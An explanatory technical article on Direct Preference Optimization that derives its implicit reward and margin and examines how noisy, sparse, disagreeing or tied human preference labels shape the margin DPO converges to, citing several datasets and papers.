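# DPO's implicit reward on noisy and non-deterministic preference data

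## What are DPO's implicit reward and its margin?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human preferences. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, labeled with the one somebody preferred, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a shorter substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, a score for every response that is defined by the language model being trained (the policy) together with a frozen copy of its starting point (the reference model).

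DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, so random, wrong or scarce labels affect the policy's probabilities, and there is no separate reward model to inspect. The labels' effect on a pair appears in its margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses.

### One preference record

A preference record has three parts: a prompt, the response an annotator preferred, and the response the annotator rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred its answer. In the three-part form that DPO uses, the data records which answer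 the annotator preferred, but not how much better the annotator found it or how many other people would have made the same choice.

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model fine-tuned on good demonstrations writes two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Developers often reuse public datasets instead. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, for instance, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a label showing which was preferred.

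*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets with richer annotations. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and either marked a preference as significant or slight or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference.

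Much of this detail disappears before training. Developers commonly take the majority vote, which records a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous verdict. They also drop close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO, and that the developers of Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses to form each pair.

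### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Call the two responses y₁ and y₂ and the prompt x, and let p be the preference probability, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. RLHF connects p to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption (one that real preferences do not always satisfy) that each response has a single numerical reward r and that

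p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Inverting the formula gives the reward difference as the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that people prefer y₁. The difference is 0 if people split evenly, log 4 (about 1.39) if 80% prefer y₁, and infinite if everyone agrees.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) likewise note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, the data determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to a constant shift.

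Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

the average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses, minus β times KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has to sample fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which takes a lot of compute.

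### From reward to policy and back

DPO is derived from the exact solution to the objective above. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*. The main steps are as follows.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. Both parts of the objective are therefore averages over the same responses, and they combine into one. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

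log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted by its reward. If the denominator summed to 1 over all responses, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It does not sum to 1, so divide it by its total, Z(x). That step adds a term, −log Z(x), which depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, and so has no influence on which policy is best. The best policy is the reweighted distribution:

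π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With β = 0.1, half a unit of extra reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to a competitor's, by e⁵, about 148.

As a recipe for building the policy, this formula is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around instead. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

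r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now subtract the reward of y₂ from the reward of y₁. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both, since both answer the same prompt, and it cancels. What remains is a difference of two log-ratios, and all four probabilities in it are ones that a language model can compute for a given text. Put that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the unknown best policy by the policy under training, and take the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choice. If the annotator preferred y₁, the loss for the record is

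−log σ( β [ log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ] ).

The replacement is valid because every policy that gives some probability to the responses being compared is the best policy for the reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This quantity is the implicit reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adjusting the policy to lower the loss amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model whose reward is written in terms of the policy.

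Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref). They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best policy. The proof shows that some policy could represent such a reward, but a particular neural network may not be able to. Liu and colleagues accordingly make DPO's appeal conditional on the policy being flexible enough to capture the underlying preferences.

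The implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero, regardless of quality. The reward is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. It leaves out a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so comparing the implicit reward of an answer about South African politics with that of a recipe is meaningless.

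### The log-ratio gap and the margin

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the expression in square brackets above, the log-ratio gap Δ. This gap is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of y₁ than of y₂, relative to the reference model. The implicit reward margin, m = βΔ, is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and "margin" alone always means m. The loss is then −log σ(m).

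The two quantities are easy to confuse because writers multiply by β at different points. Chen and colleagues use "reward margin" for m. In Lambert's sample code, the variable `logits` is Δ, and the next line multiplies it by β. But his slides also use the symbol Δ for quantities that already include β.

Four invented log-probabilities show the difference. Each is the log-probability of a whole response, the sum over its tokens.

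| | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response (y₁) | −46 | −44 | +2 |
| Second response (y₂) | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The log-ratio gap Δ is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the margin m is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so under Bradley–Terry this policy corresponds to a population in which 62% of people prefer the first response. If the true figure is 80%, the margin would have to rise to 1.39 to match it. With β = 0.5, the same four numbers would give a margin of 2.5 and a predicted preference of 92%. Δ measures how the model's probabilities have changed, but the preference that this change implies also depends on the choice of β, because m = βΔ.

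In this example the margin favours the first response, but the policy is still more likely to write the second (−43 against −44). The reference model gave the second response a much higher probability than the first, and training has removed most of that gap without reversing it.

### How the loss moves the margin

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

−βσ(−βΔ).

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss −log σ(βΔ) with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), since the derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z). Because this derivative is negative, each training step on the record tends to increase Δ. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is this derivative times the gradient of log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The factor σ(−βΔ) weights the record. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong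 order by a wide margin and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

For β = 0.1 and a record in which the annotator preferred y₁, the values are:

| Gap Δ | Margin m | Predicted preference for y₁ | Loss | Derivative with respect to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | −0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | −0.038 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | −0.012 |
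| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | −0.0007 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | −0.000005 |

The derivative shrinks quickly as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes sign. For this one record, a larger margin always gives a slightly lower loss, so no margin minimizes it.

A record with the opposite label pushes Δ down during training. If another annotator saw the same two responses and preferred y₂, the loss for that record is −log σ(−βΔ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is +βσ(βΔ). At Δ = 5 this is 0.062, compared with a magnitude of 0.038 for the record that prefers y₁. Once the margin favours y₁, the record that prefers y₂ therefore has the larger effect on Δ.

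### Why labels are random

Suppose a developer collects many labels for one pair of responses, and 80% of them favour the first. One explanation is that people have different preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but seems too long to another. Zhang and colleagues categorised the causes of disagreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Besides length, they found formatting, the assumed expertise of the reader, taste in creative writing, and prompts that could be read in two ways. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described such a server, and the other imitated its command prompt. They also found that annotators often disagreed about when and how a model should refuse.

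They attribute over 75% of the disagreements to factors of this kind, such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. They estimated this share by reading samples from each dataset themselves, and on a test of 50 pairs per dataset the three readers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's κ of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result is good evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement, but weaker evidence for the exact share. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) connects the same point to earlier research on language data, which traces disagreement to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and differing values.

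Annotators also make mistakes because they tire, misread, or fall for fluent wrong answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds drift, in which labels change over time. The simplest way to describe a mistake is as a label flip, in which the recorded label is the reverse of the annotator's preference with some probability ε. An alternative gives each annotator a reliability that multiplies the reward difference before it enters the logistic function. Liu and colleagues call this reliability β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β. In that model, if a fully reliable annotator would choose the first response 80% of the time, an annotator with half the reliability would choose it 67% of the time, and one with zero reliability would choose it 50% of the time.

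Both descriptions assume there is a preference that the annotator can get wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that there always is one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever was salient. An annotator comparing two routine greetings may pick one without preferring it. Another might choose the first response in 75% of contexts and the second in the rest, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as a real but weak preference. So disagreement and error are hard to separate in practice, and some of the variation lies within a single person.

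The remaining source of randomness would exist even if every annotator were careful and sincere, because each record is a single draw from a population of possible comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues base their analysis on the distinction between that draw and the population's preference probability. For a given pair, they define the underlying preference p as the probability that y₁ wins among all the comparisons of the two responses that the data source could produce. If p = 0.8, a single label favours y₁ four times out of five and y₂ one time in five. Neither label is an error, but one label isn't enough to determine p.

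Collecting more labels for the same pair reduces sampling error and brings the observed share close to a stable value, but it doesn't remove disagreement between people or a steady rate of labeling mistakes. Disagreement and mistakes also can't be told apart from the share alone, since a population that splits 80 to 20 and labels without error produces the same labels, on average, as a unanimous population whose labels are flipped 20% of the time.

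In the divided population, the log-odds are 1.39, so a margin of 5 would greatly exaggerate the preference. In the unanimous population, the true log-odds are infinite, and the figure of 1.39 is a result of mistakes. What margin does DPO produce when the dataset contains both labels in these proportions? What happens when it contains only one label for the pair, so that nothing balances the derivative? DPO also replaces pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards, a step that *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies as an approximation. Is there a correct margin at all if people's choices do not come from a single reward?

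## What margin does DPO aim for when people disagree?

Suppose that a very large number of people compare the same two responses, that a share p of them prefer y₁, and that training is free to give the pair any margin. A share p of the records then has the loss −log σ(m), the rest have −log σ(−m), and the average loss is

L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

Its derivative with respect to m is −pσ(−m) + (1 − p)σ(m). Because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), this simplifies to

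L′(m) = σ(m) − p.

The derivative is negative while the predicted preference σ(m) is below p and positive once it is above p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = p, which means

m = log(p/(1 − p)),

the log-odds of the preference. The second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is always positive, so the curve has no other minimum.

For the pair in which 80% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. Out of 100 records for this pair, 80 push the margin up and 20 push it down. At 1.39, each of the 80 has a weight of 0.2 and each of the 20 has a weight of 0.8, so the weights on each side total 16 and the pushes cancel. The average loss there is 0.50, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. The loss rises again past 1.39, reaching 1.01 at a margin of 5. Above a margin of about 3.3, it is higher than it was before training.

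### From the margin to the policy's probabilities

β does not appear in L(m), so the data alone determine the best margin. β determines how far the policy has to move to produce it, because Δ = m/β. Exponentiating Δ gives the best policy's odds between the two responses:

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Chen and colleagues give the same formula, but they mistakenly add an extra β in front of the log-odds when they rearrange it into a margin. For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, Δ is 13.9, so the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. For the same p and β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 4², or 16.

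| Preference p | Best margin m | Δ at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) | Δ at β = 0.5 | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1,048,576 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 9.2 | 9,801 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The policy's final odds also depend on the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the two responses log-probabilities of −46 and −40. If 80% of the population prefers the first response, ideal training with β = 0.1 makes the policy about 2,600 times as likely to write the first response as the second. With β = 0.5, the policy is still about 25 times as likely to write the second, even though its margin is correct for that population.

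The derivation assumes that each pair's margin can be adjusted independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on one pair changes the margins of others, and each margin may only come close to that pair's log-odds.

### Unanimous preferences

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues) examines the case in the last row of the table, a unanimous pair. Substituting its infinite reward difference into the formula for the best policy gives y₂ a probability of zero for every β, because infinity divided by any β is still infinite. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on the answer.

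The penalty weakens gradually as p approaches 1. To hold Δ at 13.9, the value for an 80% preference with β = 0.1, a developer would need a β of 0.33 at p = 0.99 and 0.66 at p = 0.9999. No β is large enough at p = 1. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the log-odds, which magnify small differences in p near certainty. Raising p from 99% to 99.33% adds 0.41 to the best margin, as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

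In theory, RLHF has the same problem. The same paper proves that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, which maximises the average log-odds of winning minus the KL penalty. An RLHF developer who could fit the infinite reward exactly would therefore end up with the same policy as DPO.

With unlimited labels, p would almost never be exactly 1. If one label in a thousand goes the other way, through dissent or a slip, the best margin falls from infinity to 6.9. That is less of a rescue than it sounds. At β = 0.1 it still means multiplying the odds by about 10³⁰, so a finite optimum can be as extreme, for practical purposes, as an infinite one. (A pair with a single label always looks unanimous, whatever the true p.)

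### Can DPO represent a near-tie?

At p = 0.5 the best margin is zero, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, regard this as a failure. They claim that Bradley–Terry models cannot perfectly capture pairs with p close to 0.5, and that DPO underfits such pairs at any β. (They call these pairs "non-deterministic", a narrower use of the word than usual, and they distinguish them from pairs with flipped labels.)

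Nath and colleagues argue against Bradley–Terry using an example with three responses and preferences taken from earlier work by Munos and colleagues. In the original example, rewards of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃ reproduce all three preferences exactly. Nath and colleagues then change one preference to a tie.

| Comparison | Original | With the tie | Best Bradley–Terry fit to the version with the tie |
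|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ over y₁ | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| y₃ over y₁ | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| y₂ over y₃ | 82% | 50% | 59% |

No set of rewards fits the middle column, because the tie requires y₂ and y₃ to have equal rewards and the other two comparisons require them to differ. The problem is the combination of preferences, not the tie itself. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds have to add up, so if people prefer y₂ to y₁ 90% of the time and y₃ to y₁ 67% of the time, they must prefer y₂ to y₃ 82% of the time. Changing that last preference to 95% would also break the model. If people preferred y₃ to y₁ 90% of the time, a tie between y₂ and y₃ would fit exactly.

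Nath and colleagues also use the example to argue that ties make rewards a worse guide to preferences. They compare a policy that writes y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third of the time with a policy that always writes y₃. The mixture has the higher average reward, by 0.04. People nevertheless prefer y₃ to the mixture, 50.5% of the time in the original version and 61.1% after the change. The excess over one half therefore grows about twentyfold, from 0.005 to 0.11. (The paper prints the second figure as 4/18. It should be 2/18.)

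This calculation keeps the reward of y₃ at log 2 after the change, which would be correct only if the data contained hardly any comparisons of y₂ with y₃. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives y₂ a reward of 1.47 and y₃ a reward of 1.12, which produces the last column of the table. The mixture then has an average reward of 0.49, well below that of y₃, so rewards and preferences now favour the same policy. The example shows that a Bradley–Terry fit to inconsistent preferences depends on which pairs the data contain, but not that near-ties are unusually hard to fit.

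Their argument about DPO concerns a single pair of responses that are equally likely to be preferred. They correctly find that the reward difference must then be zero. The ratio of the policy's odds to the reference model's odds therefore tends to 1. (They call this ratio the implicit reward difference, but the difference is β times the ratio's logarithm, which tends to 0.) They conclude that the policy cannot tell the two responses apart and so underfits the preference.

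But equal rewards represent p = 0.5, since σ(0) = 0.5. At a zero margin the average loss is 0.69, the lowest possible when people split evenly. β makes no difference only because zero divided by any β is zero. The policy also keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. In the example with log-probabilities of −46 and −40, it remains about 400 times as likely to write the second. Chen and colleagues use the same formula but draw the opposite conclusion, that near-ties regularize the policy because they hold it to the reference model's odds.

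At a zero margin, the weight σ(−m) on a single record is 0.5, higher than for any record the policy already ranks correctly. This contradicts Nath and colleagues' further suggestion that DPO's gradient effectively vanishes on these pairs. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) criticize DPO in *TODO* because it keeps raising one tied response and lowering the other, although neither is better. The updates cancel only when the data contain both labels in similar numbers, and in that case they should.

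The complaint is still partly right, because DPO learns only a small margin when the preference is weak. If 52% of people prefer the first response, the best margin is 0.08, and at β = 0.1 the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response over the second by 2.2. That should be enough for a developer who wants to reproduce the population's preferences. But a developer would want a larger margin if they thought the first response was clearly better and that annotators split because they couldn't see why. Nothing in the labels justifies that larger margin, so Nath and colleagues take the missing information from a separate reward model, whose scores the policy learns to match.

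A zero margin also doesn't show why the responses tied. It is the best margin both when everyone is indifferent and when half the population strongly prefers one response and half strongly prefers the other. Nor does it show whether both responses are excellent or both are useless, because the margin is only the difference between their implicit rewards.

### How often people disagree

In the most recent measurement, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons, but annotators could declare a tie, and a tie against a win counts as a disagreement. The rate therefore doesn't imply that a typical p is 0.5, even though two people choosing at random between two responses would disagree half the time. For comparison, if every pair had p = 0.8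 and nobody could declare a tie, two annotators would disagree on 32% of pairs.

Jha then compared the crowdworkers with the experts. Both groups were internally unanimous on 2,885 comparisons, 27.6% of the total. The groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because unanimous comparisons are probably the easier ones. On the human judgments of MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's creators and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. *Whose Gold?* is a preprint by a single researcher, and with two annotators per group, some of the unanimity is due to chance. Still, the result means that the preference probability, and so DPO's best margin, depends on who the annotators are. A pair can have a positive best margin for experts and a negative one for crowdworkers.

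Model-generated labels vary too. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref comparisons with the responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a more favourable result from having people relabel samples that already had human-verified labels. Annotators working without language-model tools matched the earlier label on 81% of samples in one category and 76% in another. If every pair in a category had that category's agreement rate, the best margins would be 1.45 and 1.15, close to the figure for an 80% preference. But a dataset could also average 81% if people agreed on nearly all of its easy pairs and split evenly on the hard ones.

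Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favoured opposite responses on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Those pairs can have a p near 0.5 even though no annotator is indifferent. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

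They also tested whether reward models learn to reflect the disagreement. For each dataset they trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority votes and another on every annotator's label, then evaluated both on 500 held-out pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted preference for the response the model ranked higher fell from 79% with majority votes to 67% with all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. This measure can't drop below 50%, because it always uses the response the model ranks higher, so 58% is close to correct for a tie. But on pairs that divided the annotators, Zhang and colleagues found reward differences similar to those on agreed pairs, even with all labels. The experiment used separate reward models rather than DPO policies. The result suggests that a model can have the right target for each training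 pair and still fail to recognise a divisive pair it hasn't seen.

### How common near-ties are

Figures for near-ties are less direct, because few datasets have enough labels per pair to estimate p. Guo and colleagues counted ties in three widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the ties | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Equal quality scores from GPT-4 | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback, binarized version | Equal quality scores from GPT-4 | 12.1% |
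| Chatbot Arena conversations | Tie declared by the user | 29.4% |

Nath and colleagues also report about 17% for UltraFeedback. One of the tied pairs in the binarized version answers a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses say that she was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both score 8.5. They differ in word order and in a line that reads "Confidence: 95%". The dataset still labels one as preferred, and DPO trains on that label like any other.

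Equal GPT-4 scores only roughly indicate that p = 0.5. The score combines ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities, so two quite different responses can get the same total even though people might clearly prefer one of them. People may also have no preference between responses whose scores differ by half a point.

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a Mistral model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, and plotted its reward gaps on the binarized UltraFeedback data. The average gap was 0.18, and 80% of pairs fell between −0.37 and 0.84. They read the cluster around zero as a sign that most training pairs are ambiguous. But the gaps can't be converted into shares of people, because they are one model's output and SimPO computes its rewards differently from DPO. A small gap might mean a near-tie,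 or that the model hasn't learned a preference that people do hold.

### Training with ties

Developers can record close pairs as ties instead of discarding them, and replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties a probability. Chen and colleagues tried two such statistical models from the 1960s and 1970s.

Rao and Kupper's model assumes that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than a threshold α. The first response wins with probability σ(m − α), the second wins with probability σ(−m − α), and otherwise they tie. In Davidson's model, the probabilities of a first-response win, a tie and a second-response win are in the ratio e^(m/2) : 2ν : e^(−m/2), where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1 so that two equally good responses tie half the time in either model.

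The same margin implies different preferences under the two models. At m = 1.39, Davidson's model predicts 44% wins for the first response, 44% ties and 11% wins for the second. Among people who choose a side, the first response still wins four to one, so the margin remains the log-odds of preferring it to the second. Rao and Kupper's model predicts 57%, 35% and 8%, which is more than seven to one among those who choose.

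In both models, a recorded win pushes the margin towards the winner, and a recorded tie pushes it towards zero. Plain DPO can produce a similar effect if the developer enters each tied pair twice, once in each order. The derivative of the loss is then proportional to σ(m) − 0.5, which is zero at m = 0. However, plain DPO has no way to learn from a tie that the data record as a win.

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one labelled the winner. For summarization, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as the tied pair for each prompt.

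Adding tied pairs to plain DPO's training data made its results worse at almost every distance from the reference model, although it kept the policy closer to that model. This supports the common practice of discarding tied pairs. With the same data, the two tie-aware losses performed about as well as plain DPO did with clear pairs alone, and at a smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

The margins on held-out translation pairs give more detail. These are means and standard deviations at β = 0.1:

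| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues found that DPO trained only on clear pairs predicted a near-certain winner for most tied pairs, sometimes one response and sometimes the other. The margins on these pairs had a large standard deviation, and a margin of 13 means a predicted preference above 99.999%. Their average was still near zero, the theoretical optimum for a tie, because the large positive and negative errors cancelled. Including tied pairs in training reduced the spread even under plain DPO, and the tie-aware losses reduced it further.

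Guo and colleagues used a loss with the same formula as Rao and Kupper's and reached a similar conclusion on chat data, though their results are less consistent. When they trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback pairs of which 20% were ties, DPO's accuracy on clear test pairs fell from 76.4% to 75.0%, and their own loss's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. With 1,500 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. DPO's average score on a set of general benchmarks, using the same model, was 66.2 with no ties in the training data, 70.8 with 20% ties and 65.6 with 30%. Swings this large probably reflect unstable training as much as the effect of ties.

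Most of the tied pairs in these experiments came from automatic scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applies the same idea to separate reward models, lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation, citing the cost of collecting them. Guo and colleagues, however, also trained on Chatbot Arena data, where users had declared the ties themselves. With 17% ties in the training data, accuracy on clear pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with their loss and fell from 77.5% to 76.3% with DPO.

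## What happens when each pair has only a few labels?

Developers never observe p. For a given pair the training data contain n labels, k of which favour y₁, and the average loss has the same form as before with the observed share k/n in place of p. Its minimum is therefore at

m = log(k/(n − k)).

With only a few labels, the best margin can be far from the log-odds of p, and it is infinite when the labels are unanimous. Suppose three annotators label the pair in which 80% of people prefer the first response, y₁. The log-odds of p is 1.39, but no possible set of three labels gives a margin near that. All three annotators favour y₁ 51% of the time, which gives an infinite margin. They split two to one for y₁ 38% of the time, which gives 0.69, and two to one for y₂ 10% of the time, which gives −0.69. In the remaining 0.8% of cases, all three favour y₂ and the best margin is minus infinity.

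The chance that n independent labels agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Labels per pair | Unanimous, p = 0.5 | Unanimous, p = 0.8 | Unanimous, p = 0.99 | Unanimous for y₂, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 95% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 90% | 0.00001% |

To bring the chance of unanimity below 1%, a developer would need 21 labels per pair at p = 0.8 and 459 at p = 0.99.

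Most datasets are in the first row. If a developer collects one label for each of 10,000 pairs that all have p = 0.8, the loss pushes about 8,000 margins towards infinity and about 2,000 towards minus infinity, in favour of the response that most people reject. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* makes this point with the same 80% figure, and adds that the risk is greatest where the number of possible prompts and responses is very large, as it is for language models. A majority vote only partly helps. With three annotators per pair, the vote picks the less popular response 10% of the time instead of 20%, but each pair still has a single record, so the best margin is still infinite.

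### When the best margins are finite

When a dataset compares the same response with several others, unanimous labels within one pair don't determine whether the best-fitting rewards are finite. Ford published the exact condition in 1957. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states it, the Bradley–Terry model has a unique set of finite best-fitting rewards (up to an additive constant) if and only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other. A single pair can be split only one way, so each response must have won at least once.

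*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent version that is easier to check. Each comparison becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and the condition holds if you can get from any response to any other by following arrows.

Suppose three labels put three responses in a total order: y₁ beat y₂, y₂ beat y₃, and y₁ beat y₃. No arrow leads to y₁, so the condition fails. Raising the reward of y₁ or lowering the reward of y₃ always lowers the loss, so all three margins are infinite.

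If the last label is reversed, the three responses form a cycle in which y₁ beat y₂, y₂ beat y₃ and y₃ beat y₁. A chain of wins then leads from each response to every other, so the best rewards are finite. Each response has one win and one loss, so by symmetry the rewards are equal and every margin is zero. DPO's best policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds among the three responses, even though any one of the labels alone would have produced an infinite margin.

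A single dissenting label can make every margin finite, depending on which pair it concerns. If a second annotator is added to the total order and prefers y₃ to y₁, the best margins become 0.42 for y₁ over y₂, 0.42 for y₂ over y₃ and 0.84 for y₁ over y₃. The first two pairs still have only one label each, but the Bradley–Terry model requires their margins to add up to the margin for the third pair, on which the annotators disagreed. If the second annotator had preferred y₂ to y₁ instead, the margin between y₁ and y₂ would be zero, but both margins over y₃ would be infinite because y₃ would still have no wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects this mix of finite and infinite margins to quasi-complete separation in logistic regression, where some fitted probabilities are exactly 1 and others are not.

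The condition also fails if nobody compared the two groups. The loss then contains no information about the gap between them, and more labels within each group won't add any.

In a typical DPO dataset each response appears in one pair with one label, so the condition fails for every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO's log-ratio gap is then infinite at every global minimum, for every β above zero, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. A real policy doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair while the policy can have billions of parameters.

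### Three responses trained almost to the limit

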